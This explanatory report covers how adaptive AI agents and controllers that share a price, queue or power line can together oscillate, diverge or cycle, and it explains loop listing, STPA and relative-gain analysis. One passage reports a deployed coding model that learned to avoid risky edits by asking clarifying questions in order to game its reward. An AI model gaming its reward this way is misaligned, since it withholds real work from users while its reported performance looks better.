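# Stability of adaptive AI systems that share a market or infrastructure

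## How separate systems become one feedback loop

Many automated systems act on a shared market or piece of infrastructure. Pricing programs sell the same goods in one marketplace, battery controllers charge from one power line, and software agents send requests to one queue. Each system reads a quantity, such as a price, a voltage or the length of the queue, and then acts in a way that changes it. Control engineers call this feedback, which a Caltech textbook defines as two or more connected dynamical systems influencing each other. This feedback can arise without any owner planning it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, points out that the shared environment couples agents that act independently, and that no single agent observes the whole system.

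A group of systems that share a variable, meaning a quantity they all read and change, is stable if that variable returns to rest after a disturbance. The group oscillates if the variable keeps swinging, and it diverges if the variable moves ever further away. Any of these can happen even when every member works well alone. Adaptive systems change their rules for acting during use, so a group that was stable last month may no longer be, even if nobody has added or removed a member.

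### The arithmetic of too many correctors

Take a shared variable with a target value, and let x be its deviation from the target: a line voltage 10 volts too high, say. An automated system measures x at regular intervals and removes a fraction k of it. What remains at the next step is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) = (1 − k)·x(t).

The fraction k is the system's gain, the size of its response for a given size of input. With k = 0.3, the 10 volts shrink slowly and safely to 7, then 4.9, then 3.43.

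Now put n such systems on the same line. They all measure the same x at the same moment, and each removes its 30% as if it were alone, because nothing in its reading shows that the others are about to do likewise. The corrections add up:

x(t+1) = (1 − nk)·x(t).

The group gain is K = nk. The table shows how a deviation of 10 volts changes over four steps, with k = 0.3 throughout.

| Systems (n) | Group gain (K) | Multiplier (1 − K) | Deviation at steps 1 to 4 | Behaviour |
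|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7, 4.9, 3.43, 2.40 | smooth return |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | almost immediate return |
| 5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −5, 2.5, −1.25, 0.63 | dying oscillation |
| 6 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −8, 6.4, −5.12, 4.10 | slowly dying oscillation |
| 7 | 2.1 | −1.1 | −11, 12.1, −13.31, 14.64 | growing oscillation |

With seven systems, each takes off 3 volts, 21 in all, which leaves the line 11 volts too low. At the next step each adds 3.3 volts, which leaves the line 12.1 volts too high.

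After t steps the deviation is (1 − K)^t times its starting value. It shrinks only if 1 − K lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the group is stable only when K is between 0 and 2. If K is between 0 and 1, the variable returns gradually without overshooting. If K is between 1 and 2, it overshoots at every step, by a smaller amount each time. At exactly 2, the deviation alternates between +10 and −10 indefinitely. If K is negative, the systems push the variable away from its target, and the deviation grows without changing sign.

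For a single system, K equals k, and 0.3 is well within the stable range, so each of the seven systems passes when tested alone. Together they are unstable, because K must stay below 2 and 2/0.3 is about 6.7, which allows only six systems. The seventh is identical to the other six and has no fault that an inspection could find. Testing systems alone can also lead to the wrong setting. The best setting for one system is k = 1, which removes the whole deviation in one step, but two systems with that setting never settle, and three double the deviation at every step.

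The gains in this simplified example need not be equal, because K is their sum. Timing matters more. The oscillation occurs because all seven systems act on the same reading at once. If they acted in turn, each measuring after the previous one had finished, about 8% of the deviation (0.7⁷) would remain and there would be no oscillation. Delay, the time between a measurement and the moment when the resulting correction shows in the shared variable, makes the problem worse because systems keep correcting a deviation that is already gone. With delay, the safe range for K is narrower than 0 to 2.

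### What counts as adapting

So far k has been a constant. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes non-adaptive agents, whose strategies stay fixed while their actions and the state of the environment change, from adaptive agents, whose strategies also change. Adaptive agents update their strategies with a learning algorithm that has its own settings, such as the learning rate (how far a system changes its rule in one update). If the systems in the example are adaptive, k becomes k(t), and the group gain can drift.

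K can drift towards instability even when every retraining run improves its own system's score. Suppose five systems each correct a fraction k = 0.3 of a deviation, so that their sum K is 1.5, and each owner retrains in a simulator containing no other system. Larger fractions score better there, because a lone system with a larger fraction (up to 1) clears the deviation sooner. Once every k has reached 0.4, K is 2 and the oscillation no longer dies out.

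Current AI systems can change their rules in several ways, not all of which look like training. The most direct is online reinforcement learning, in which a deployed model learns from the responses it gets. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor does this, releasing a new version of its model as often as every five hours. The feedback loop went wrong even with only one learner. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Editing rates fell until the team noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that updates a model's weights from its behavior in deployment, behind an ordinary chat interface, to keep up with changing user requests and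 tool definitions. Periodic offline retraining, an older practice, changes the rules less often but probably by more each time.

Most agents built on language models run with fixed weights because continual updates are costly and complex, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). These agents can learn in use only through the prompt, the context or a memory. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four environments. Mean success was 28.8% without adaptation and 49.4% when the agent kept its earlier attempts in context. Adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%, so memory alone supplied about nine tenths of the gain. Agents with memory also looked things up less and often skipped inspecting and verifying the task in front of them. The experiment did not involve a shared market, but an agent that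 acted on a remembered price instead of reading the current one would, in effect, add delay to the feedback loop.

Operators also change prompts and tools. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concerns the harness, the software that manages a model's context, tools and execution, and starts from the fact that a better harness can raise performance without changing the weights. An operator may classify such a change as configuration, but it can still affect stability because the system now responds differently to the same x. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) puts memory, learning, interaction and tool use into one dynamical model. A system counts as frozen only if all of these stay fixed while it acts.

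### Five kinds of undesirable dynamics

Hammond and colleagues sort the problems into feedback loops, cycles, chaos, phase transitions and distributional shift. Their best-known example of a runaway loop is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to amplify a sudden fall in US share prices. A smaller case from 2011 shows the mechanism better. Two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using formulas to price an out-of-print book on fly genetics. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price, while bordeebook charged 127% of profnath's. Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule produces a fixed price. Together, the two rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27, in every round. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, before profnath noticed. Starting from $100, it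 would take about 52 rounds to get there. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) recounts that the case was discovered when a biologist's postdoc wanted a copy for the lab. In the terms of the example, K is negative here, so the price grows without oscillating. Self-reinforcement also occurs among language models. In most of the 13 populations in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), stronger mutual influence made the final popularity of songs harder to predict.

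Cycles are oscillations that neither die out nor grow. The linear example produces one only at exactly K = 2, but real systems have caps and minimum step sizes that can hold a growing oscillation at a constant size. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) analyzes such a case, with two AI agents in one mobile radio network. One agent lowers latency by adding spare capacity, and the other saves energy by removing it. If the gain around their loop exceeds one and they act on delayed observations, the point of balance is unstable and the network enters a repeating cycle. The analysis predicts that the cycle vanishes when either agent is off. Learning can also produce cycles. Under modest conditions, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, reliably finds the best policy for a single agent, but with several agents it can cycle forever. Hammond and colleagues add that a cycle need not be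 harmful in itself, though it can destroy a property that designers were relying on. Their example is the second-price auction, whose rules make truthful bidding the best strategy, a property that can be lost when automated bidders fail to settle. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that pairs of language-model agents that could not exchange messages also began to alternate, most of them switching action in every round.

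A chaotic system follows fixed rules but cannot be predicted for long, because tiny differences grow. The linear example cannot be chaotic, because chaos requires a variable to stay within bounds while nearby starting points separate, and this cannot happen when the response is a fixed proportion of x. Learning rules often respond nonlinearly, which makes chaos possible. Hammond and colleagues review theoretical work that finds chaos in a wide range of multi-agent learning models, and in some of them it becomes the norm as the number of agents grows.

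A phase transition is an abrupt change of regime after a small change in conditions. For example, adding the seventh system raises the group gain only from 1.8 to 2.1, but it turns a shrinking oscillation into a growing one. Among learning agents, a change in how much they explore can alter the number of equilibria in a game and whether they are stable. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that interventions on populations of frontier models either made them jump between a few fixed states or had no effect, where the theory under test predicted a smooth response.

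Distributional shift means that the data a system meets in use differ from the data it learned from, and other agents continually cause it. For example, a controller might be trained on logs from a period with three systems on the line, when deviations disappeared almost at once. If it were then installed beside six others, the line would behave quite differently. Hammond and colleagues worry particularly about negotiating agents that have trained against too narrow a range of tactics and become badly overconfident when the stakes are high.

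### Evidence of chaos since 2025

In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, chaotic dynamics "have not been seen in today's frontier AI systems", though researchers have since come closer to observing them.

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had five language-model agents debate a policy choice for 20 rounds, on a deterministic set-up where exact reruns gave identical transcripts. Rewording the scenario without changing its meaning made the debates drift apart, often to a different recommendation. The researchers fitted a slope to the logarithm of the distance between runs, as a stand-in for the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby paths separate. The slope was positive in nearly all of 12 scenarios, but the growth was modest. In one scenario, on commercial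 models with identical prompts, the slope ranged from 0.022 to 0.095 per round depending on the make-up of the committee, which multiplies the distance by between 1.5 and 5 over the 17 rounds of the fit. The distance is also bounded, because the agents divide their preferences among three options, so a positive slope over so few rounds is not enough to distinguish chaos from committees settling on one of several positions. Shimao and colleagues do not claim chaos in the strict sense. In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) traced the sensitivity to places where two candidate words were nearly tied, and again disclaimed any finding of chaos.

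Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, finds chaos in an unusual loop. Ordinary text generation picks a word and feeds it back into the model. Jones instead fed back the probability-weighted average of all the candidate words, which turns the model into a smooth mathematical map. Across open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, adjusting the temperature (how sharply the model favours its top candidates) and adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state moved this loop between repeating text and chaos. When Jones coupled two copies, the difference between them grew at about the rate that the theory of coupled chaotic maps predicts. This is the closest thing yet to interacting AI systems in a chaotic regime, but it involves two copies of one model in a laboratory loop, and Jones stresses that ordinary generation is a different system.

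The 2025 statement still seems to hold for separately owned frontier systems that interact only through a price or a load. The funding list in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties* includes the question of what conditions make such groups unstable.

### Stable and still harmful

In the example, x is the distance from a target, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not the target is a good one. Reid and colleagues describe sales agents in an online marketplace that each learn from watching prices that rivals match a cut and often follow a rise. Prices settle well above the competitive level although the agents exchange no messages, and a monitor that checks only for oscillation would not flag such a market. Reid and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in markets with two or three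 sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted algorithmic pricing.

### Who has to judge

Three parties may have to decide whether a group is stable, and they know different parts of K. The operator of one system knows its own k and can switch its learning off, but usually doesn't know n or anyone else's gain. The operator of the market or network observes x directly and can count the participants, but knows their rules only from how they behave. The supervisor, such as a financial regulator or an energy authority, may be able to demand information from both, but mostly receives it late. Where several organisations' agents share an environment, Reid and colleagues assign each control either to the deploying organisation or to the shared framework under which the organisations operate, to show policymakers who can act on each risk and where nobody can. They place most of the effective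 controls on destabilising dynamics with the shared framework. Hammond and colleagues note that the model cards auditors rely on describe single systems, frozen before deployment, so an auditor with complete and accurate cards for all seven controllers on the line could not tell from them that K is 2.1.

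## Listing who reacts to what, how fast and after what delay

To calculate a group gain, an operator needs to know how many systems act on the shared variable, how strongly, and when. Finding out starts with a list that has one row for each system, or one row for each group of near-identical systems with their number beside it. Each row has six entries:

- what the system measures
- what it changes
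- how often it acts
- how often it updates its rule
- how old its data are when its action takes effect
- who can stop it, and how quickly

The entry for what a system changes includes its side effects. For agents built on language models, this entry can go out of date while the agent is running. Reid and colleagues warn that such an agent can open new channels, or follow a link from another party's agent, and so act on things its owner never reviewed.

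How often a system acts means little without the age of its data. Suppose a voltage controller removes 30% of the deviation it reads and acts every minute, but its meter refreshes only every five minutes. If the line is 10 volts too high when the meter refreshes, the controller takes off 3 volts five times and leaves the line 5 volts too low. Its gain per refresh is 1.5 instead of 0.3. Two such controllers on the same line have a combined gain of 3, and the voltage error grows with each refresh. The age should run from the measurement to the moment the correction takes effect, including queues, caches and retries, and the list should give the worst value as well as the usual one.

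The list should also record who triggers each rule update. Reid and colleagues expect agents from different organisations to run on the same few commercial models, and an organisation cannot see which model the others use unless the market's rules require disclosure. So one release by a model provider could change many rows of the list on the same day.

The last entry needs a time as well as a name. Seven controllers with a group gain of 2.1, acting once a minute, make the deviation 10% larger every minute. If an engineer takes 50 minutes to stop them and nothing else trips first, the deviation will grow to about 117 times its original size. The order to stop also has to reach the system. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at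 the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

### Tracing each action back to an input

The completed rows can be drawn as a diagram, with an arrow from each quantity to every system that measures it and from each system to every quantity it changes. The diagram also needs arrows for effects that involve no automated system, such as a price affecting demand or a load heating a cable. Any path along the arrows that returns to its starting point is a feedback loop. Training data belong in the diagram too. A loop through a sales log is easy to leave out because it closes only when the system next retrains. Linking systems through quantities rather than directly to each other also saves work, since seven controllers on one line form 21 pairs but need only 14 arrows.

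A computer can find the loops in a long list once its rows are numbered. It builds a square matrix M with a 1 in row i and column j if system i changes something that affects what system j measures, and a 0 otherwise. If the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix power Mᵖ is nonzero, system i's action returns to it in p steps. This method finds every loop in the list but doesn't measure how strong each one is.

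### A market where buyers' agents switch supplier

Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as insurance or retail energy, where a few main sellers offer much the same service and many agents shop for consumers. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. It responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all switch to the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price in turn. The market is hypothetical, but major retailers already run systems that reprice against competitors many times a day. The intervals in this table are invented for illustration.

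| Entry | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | What one seller can see of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | All sellers' prices | Own customer numbers, rivals' prices | Little; it can guess |
| Changes | The customer's supplier | Own price | Rivals' prices, and its own gains and losses of customers |
| Acts | Every hour | Every midnight | When rivals reprice, but not how often buyers' agents check |
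| Updates its rule | When the model provider releases a version | Weekly | Nothing |
| Age of data | Up to an hour | Up to a day | Nothing |
| Who can stop it | The customer or the agent's vendor | The seller's pricing team | Perhaps a contact at a rival |

Prices connect the buyers' and sellers' agents in a feedback loop. They determine where the buyers' agents go, and the sellers' agents use the resulting customer numbers to set the next prices. A shorter loop runs among the sellers, who read each other's prices. This kind of loop drove up the price of the book about flies. A slower loop runs through the weekly retraining, because each seller's sales log records customers who leave over tiny price differences, and an agent that learns from the log will treat that as normal demand.

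In an example of the main loop, three sellers charge 98, 100 and 101, and every buyer's agent picks the cheapest. At midnight, the seller with the customers raises its price by 6, and the other two cut theirs by 3.

| Day | Seller A | Seller B | Seller C | Customers go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 | 101 | A |
| 2 | 104 | 97 | 98 | B |
| 3 | 101 | 103 | 95 | C |
| 4 | 98 | 100 | 101 | A |

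Day 4 is the same as day 1, so the cycle repeats indefinitely. Every customer changes supplier every day, and prices stay between 95 and 104. If the customer numbers reach the sellers one day later, with the same rules and starting prices, prices range from 89 to 110. A one-day error in a single entry, the age of the data, would therefore more than double the width of the range.

Seller A sees customers arrive on day 1 and leave on day 2, which looks like ordinary price-sensitive demand. It can work out its rivals' repricing times from their public prices, but it can see little of the buyers' side. Reid and colleagues explain that a company cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of another organisation's agents, and that each organisation keeps its own logs. The vendor of a buyer's agent may have even more trouble noticing the loop, because one agent moves one customer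 and so has almost no effect on prices. Tracing the effects of a single agent therefore gives a path too weak to matter, and the loop becomes visible only if all the buyers' agents are grouped in one row. The marketplace's operator can see every price and perhaps every switch, but not the last three entries.

### Why loops go unnoticed

Engineers knew about such loops well before today's agents. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, separates direct feedback loops, in which a model influences its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page and another the reviews shown beside them. Improving either system changes what users click, which changes the other's behaviour. The two systems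 can also have different owners. Sculley and colleagues give the example of stock-prediction models at two investment companies, where a bug in one could affect what the other buys.

Sculley and colleagues give several reasons why feedback loops go unnoticed. A team may write a model's predictions to a file or log, and another team, short of time, may start using them without telling anyone. They call such users undeclared consumers. Compilers can trace how pieces of code depend on each other, but tools that do this for data were rare. Loops are also harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may when models update infrequently. They suggest restricting access as one remedy. If the operator of a price feed or queue keeps access logs, it can compare them with the loop list, and any system that appears in the logs but has no row in the list is an undeclared consumer.

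A loop can be missed even when the records are good. Mogul (2006) argued in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* that complex systems often behave in ways that are hard to predict from their components, and that unwanted behaviour of this kind would increase as software became larger and more interconnected. His examples include London's Millennium Footbridge, where walkers adjusted their steps to the bridge's sway and so increased it. He wanted researchers to classify such failures and their causes, then develop ways to detect, predict and reduce them.

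Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a thread of paper reviews for a Brown University course, objected to treating such failures as a distinct kind. Whoever writes software generally has a global view of it, Gomez argued, so failing to predict its behaviour is no different from building a buggy system. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI, thinks such failures are probably just unexpected, but that it may still be useful to treat them as different in kind. The supplier market supports Rushby's first point, since anyone who compares the two rules can predict the cycle with pencil and paper. If that is typical, careful listing should find many loops in advance. Gomez's objection is weaker here, because nobody has a global view of a market of separately owned agents. Hammond and colleagues add that today's AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation",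 so their rules may first interact in the live market.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Even a single owner with access to everything can miss an interaction. On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region, and many other services failed with it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to two automated processes working on the same DNS records, which computers use to find the address for a name.

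A program called the Planner regularly produced new plans for these records, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. AWS ran three copies so that the service could survive the failure of one. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force. That night one Enactor was unusually slow and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and began deleting old ones. Just then the slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan, which emptied the service's main record and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure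 began.

A loop list would probably have flagged the Enactors. Its "what it changes" entry would include both the records and the stored plans that other Enactors might be using. The accurate "age of data" entry for the check would be "no upper limit", because retries could continue indefinitely. But the process normally finished quickly, so someone filling in the list might well have written "seconds". The list also would not have shown that deleting the active plan blocks all later repairs, because that depends on details of the code. The failure was a single unlucky sequence of events, not an oscillation, and a list does not cover the possible sequences.

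Later that night the outage produced two real feedback loops. In one, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew its lease on so many of them that attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established recovery procedure and broke the loop by limiting incoming work and restarting machines. A list of who reacts to what would have shown that timeouts lengthen the queue and a longer queue causes more timeouts, but not the load above which the queue keeps growing.

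The other loop involved load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers. A backlog in another system delayed the network settings of new servers, so health checks on them alternated between failing and passing. Automation removed the servers from service after each failure and restored them after each pass. This extra load slowed the health-check system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed even more capacity. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and switched the failover off at 9:36. A list with only typical delays would have missed this, because the network settings normally arrived in time. None of these programs learned, so the outage is evidence about shared variables and old data but not about how adaptation would add to the trouble.

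### Hazard analysis with several controllers

Safety engineers already have a method for much of this work, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. It treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps, in which the analyst names the losses and hazards to prevent, draws the controllers with their actions and feedback, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out what could cause them.

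Most items in the loop list have a counterpart in STPA. The first two correspond to feedback and control actions. Late or missing feedback is a standard cause to look for, and controllers higher in the diagram have authority over those below them. Rule updates get less attention. The handbook mentions control rules that become inadequate over time, but the method was developed around engineered components. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore reinterprets the steps for controllers that are trained neural networks.

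One of the handbook's diagrams shows two controllers acting in parallel on one process, with no link between them. Leveson and Thomas note that this lets each act quickly, but that each may make wrong assumptions about what the other is doing. The analyst considers four ways an action can be unsafe: the controller fails to take it, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. For AWS, this could have produced the entry "an Enactor applies a plan after another Enactor has applied a newer one", though such an entry is easier to write after the outage. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep such entries even where a safeguard exists, so the Enactor's one-time check would not have justified removing it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies wrong timing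 and duration as particularly hard to deal with where AI systems act much faster than the people controlling them.

STPA does not calculate whether a group is stable. Leveson and Thomas say that the diagram of controllers "is not an executable model", and they cover tuning in a footnote, which lists instability as one possible result of a controller's wrong assumptions about the process. An analyst could still write down "the controllers together remove too much of the deviation" as a hazard and derive a requirement from it. But the limit of six controllers came from k = 0.3, which the diagram doesn't include. Adding a seventh controller makes the group unstable, but only adds one box to the diagram.

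## Measuring how strongly the systems affect one another

A list of loops shows which systems can affect each other, but not whether the effect is large enough to matter. Chemical plants have long had this problem because a single column or boiler often has several controllers that disturb one another. In 1966 the engineer Edgar Bristol published a simple measure of this disturbance, the relative gain array, which plant engineers still use. For instance, *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026) applies it to the kiln section of a cement plant.

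### The same change, measured twice

The test takes two runs. In the first, the engineer opens the other loops by switching off their controllers, moves one input by a small step, and records how far the output has moved once everything settles. In the second, the engineer closes the other loops, makes the same step, and records the output's movement once the other controllers have brought their own outputs back to target. The relative gain λ is the first movement divided by the second.

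With two loops, the settled outputs y1 and y2 depend on the inputs u1 and u2 like this:

y1 = p11·u1 + p12·u2
y2 = p21·u1 + p22·u2

Here p12 is how far output 1 moves for one unit of input 2. With the second loop open, u2 stays put and the gain from u1 to y1 is p11. With the second loop closed, its controller holds y2 at zero deviation, which requires u2 = −(p21/p22)·u1. Putting that into the first equation gives a gain of p11 − p12·p21/p22. Dividing the first gain by the second gives

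λ = p11·p22 / (p11·p22 − p12·p21).

An engineer who knows the four open-loop gains can calculate λ without the second run. If either cross gain, p12 or p21, is zero, λ is 1. The ratio p12·p21/(p11·p22) measures the strength of the path through the other loop and back, and the small-gain condition also limits this strength.

For more loops, the engineer writes the open-loop gains as a matrix P and multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the transposed inverse of P. Every row and column of the resulting table sums to 1, and the units cancel, so measuring a price in cents instead of euros doesn't change the table (Skogestad and Postlethwaite, 2005, *Multivariable Feedback Control*).

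### Two loops that work alone and fail together

The textbook chapter *Interaction* and Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* lecture slides use the same standard example. The gains are p11 = 1, p12 = 2, p21 = 1 and p22 = 1, so λ = 1/(1 − 2) = −1.

Suppose the first controller raises u1 by 1 because y1 is too low. Both outputs rise by 1. The second controller then lowers u2 by 1 to return y2 to its previous value, which reduces y1 by 2. As a result, y1 ends up 1 lower than it started.

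This is the extreme case, in which the second controller restores y2 completely. A weaker one sets u2 = −k2·y2 and restores it only partly. The settled gain from u1 to y1 is then

(1 − k2)/(1 + k2).

It is 1 when k2 = 0, one third when k2 = 0.5 and zero when k2 = 1. Above 1 it is negative.

To find out when the pair becomes unstable, the timing has to come in. In the example every effect passes through two lags of one time unit each, which engineers write as 1/(s + 1)², where s stands for the rate at which a signal grows or decays. The first controller reacts to the present error and to the error accumulated so far, with the formula 1 + 1/s. Closing both loops and clearing the fractions leaves

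s⁴ + 3s³ + (4 + k2)s² + (3 + k2)s + (1 − k2) = 0.

The pair is stable if every solution s has a negative real part. That requires all the coefficients to be positive, and the last one is positive only when k2 is below 1. The remaining requirement, from the standard Routh test, reduces to 2k2² + 24k2 + 18 > 0, which holds for every positive k2. The stability limit is therefore k2 = 1, where the settled gain changes sign.

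*Interaction* puts the instability at k2 = 0.8, which is inconsistent with its own formula. At 0.8 the pair is stable but very slow. The slowest part of the response has a time constant of about 18 time units, compared with 2 when the second controller is off. When the chapter's simulation ends after 20 units, y1 is still about 16% short of its target. At 1.6, the largest value in the simulation, the error doubles about every six units.

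Swapping the inputs fixes the instability, so that the first controller steers y1 with u2 and the second steers y2 with u1. The settled gain of the first loop becomes (2 + k2)/(1 + k2), which falls from 2 towards 1 as k2 grows and never changes sign. The relative gain of this pairing is 2, and the pair is stable for every positive k2. Engineers call the choice of which controller gets which input the pairing problem.

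Tests on one loop at a time cannot reveal these interactions. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), a benchmark on coupled water tanks with a relative gain of −0.06, reports the same limitation for a common automatic tuning experiment. The settings that worked there gave one loop most of the control authority and left the other to make small adjustments. A language model proposed these settings from the measured coupling, and an optimizer refined them.

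### Reading the relative gain

Closing the other loop divides a loop's own gain by λ, and the reading rules follow from that.

| λ | Effect of closing the other loop | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Gain hardly changes | Keep the pairing |
| 0.67 to 1.5 | Gain multiplied by 0.67 to 1.5 | Usually safe |
| 0.5 to 0.67 | Gain multiplied by 1.5 to 2 | Consider decoupling |
| 0 to 0.5 | Gain more than doubles | Swap the pairing |
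| Above 1.5 | Gain falls by more than a third | Consider decoupling |
| Below 0 | Effect reverses | Avoid the pairing |

Relative gains (λ) near 0 are dangerous for the same reason as too many correctors on one line. A system that corrects 30% of a deviation when tested alone corrects about 0.3/λ of it when the other loop is closed and much faster. At λ = 0.17, the correction is about 1.8 times the deviation, close to the stability limit of 2. Skogestad and Postlethwaite simulated a pair of controllers with this relative gain and found it stable but very oscillatory. At large values, the loops counteract each other so strongly that each seems to have lost its effect. Skogestad and Postlethwaite regard relative gains of about 5 to 10 or more, at the speeds that matter for control, as a sign that the process is fundamentally difficult to control.

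A system can respond acceptably even when its controllers are paired with the wrong variables. Skogestad and Postlethwaite imagine that each of them, one in Norway and the other in Britain, adjusts the heating in his own office according to the temperature in the other's. By trial and error, they found settings that worked tolerably, though poorly, in simulation. The arrangement works only because the two controllers form one long loop, so if either man switches his off, neither room's temperature is controlled.

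### What happens when one loop drops out

That dependence is the main danger of a negative relative gain. It matters most for controllers with integral action, which keep adjusting for as long as any error remains. The voltage controllers that each remove a fraction of the deviation at every step work this way. Grosdidier (1986), in *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control*, proved that if such a loop has a negative relative gain, at least one of three things must be true, whatever the controller settings: the whole group is unstable, the loop is unstable by itself, or the others become unstable when it is removed. The proof assumes that the process itself is stable, that the loop's controller reads only its own output and moves only its own input, and that no other controller uses either of them. The other controllers can take any form.

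A loop can drop out without anyone switching it off. A full battery or a pricing agent at its price cap can no longer respond, which affects the other systems as if it were absent. So a loop list with a "who can stop it" column also needs to cover what the rest of the group does after that loop stops.

The Niederlinski index is a second check for this. It is the determinant of the gain matrix P divided by the product of its diagonal entries, which are the systems' own gains. If the index is negative, the whole group or at least one of the loops by itself is unstable, again assuming a stable process and integral action. *Pairing Criteria for Decentralized Control of Unstable Plants* (Hovd and Skogestad, 1994) shows that for two loops the index is 1/λ. For three or more loops, the index and λ carry different information. Grosdidier also corrected Niederlinski's original theorem, which implied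 that if the index is positive and each loop is stable alone, turning all the controllers down far enough always stabilises the group. This is true only for one or two loops, and even then the group can be unstable if the gains are too high.

An example from Skogestad and Postlethwaite shows why the index should also cover the groups that remain after a failure. Three loops have the gain matrix

| | u1 | u2 | u3 |
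|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| y2 | 0.2 | 1 | −1 |
| y3 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

The determinant is 48 and the diagonal product is 100, so the index is 0.48, which does not indicate a problem. But without loop 2, the index of the remaining pair is (10·10 − 20·11)/100 = −1.2. This means that if loops 1 and 3 are each stable alone, they are unstable together unless loop 2 stabilizes them. The relative gain of loop 2 is the second index divided by the first, −1.2/0.48 = −2.5, so the array reveals the problem in this case. In a four-loop example from the same book, all four relative gains are positive but the index is −18.65, so it is best to calculate both the index and the array.

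With two loops, one of the two pairings always has a positive relative gain, but with three there may be no pairing whose relative gains are all positive. Grosdidier reproduces a case where every possible pairing includes a negative value. The solution in such cases is to give up on fully separate controllers.

### Decoupling and what it has to know

A static decoupler sits between the controllers and the process. It uses the inverse of P to convert each controller's request into a combination of inputs that moves only that controller's output. In the example with gains 1, 2, 1, 1, the decoupler responds to a request to raise y1 by 1 by lowering u1 by 1 and raising u2 by 1. This changes y1 by −1 + 2 = 1 and y2 by −1 + 1 = 0. To raise y2 by 1, it raises u1 by 2 and lowers u2 by 1, which leaves y1 unchanged.

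Decoupling requires all four gains, not just each system's own, and someone with authority over both inputs. It also requires accuracy, to a degree that depends on the relative gain λ. For a distillation column with a relative gain of 35, Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the gains 87.8, −86.4, 108.2 and −109.6. A decoupler built from these figures moves the two outputs by 1 and 0 as intended. If the first input is 1% larger than requested, the outputs move by 1.35 and 0.43. In the example with λ = −1, the same error moves them by 0.99 and −0.01. Skogestad and Postlethwaite therefore advise against decouplers for processes with large relative gains, but separate control also works badly for those processes.

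*Interaction* adds that a static decoupler cancels the coupling only for slow changes, so the loops behind it must also be slow. Bernhardsson and Åström describe problems when an input reaches its limit or an operator takes manual control, because a controller behind an ordinary decoupler has no information about what the other controller is contributing.

A company that runs both a pricing agent and a delivery-slot agent could build a decoupler, as could a power-line operator with access to all the controllers. Rival sellers probably could not, because each would need to know the other's gains and have some control over the other's prices, and that arrangement would probably raise competition-law problems.

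### Measuring the effect of a price while rivals hold still

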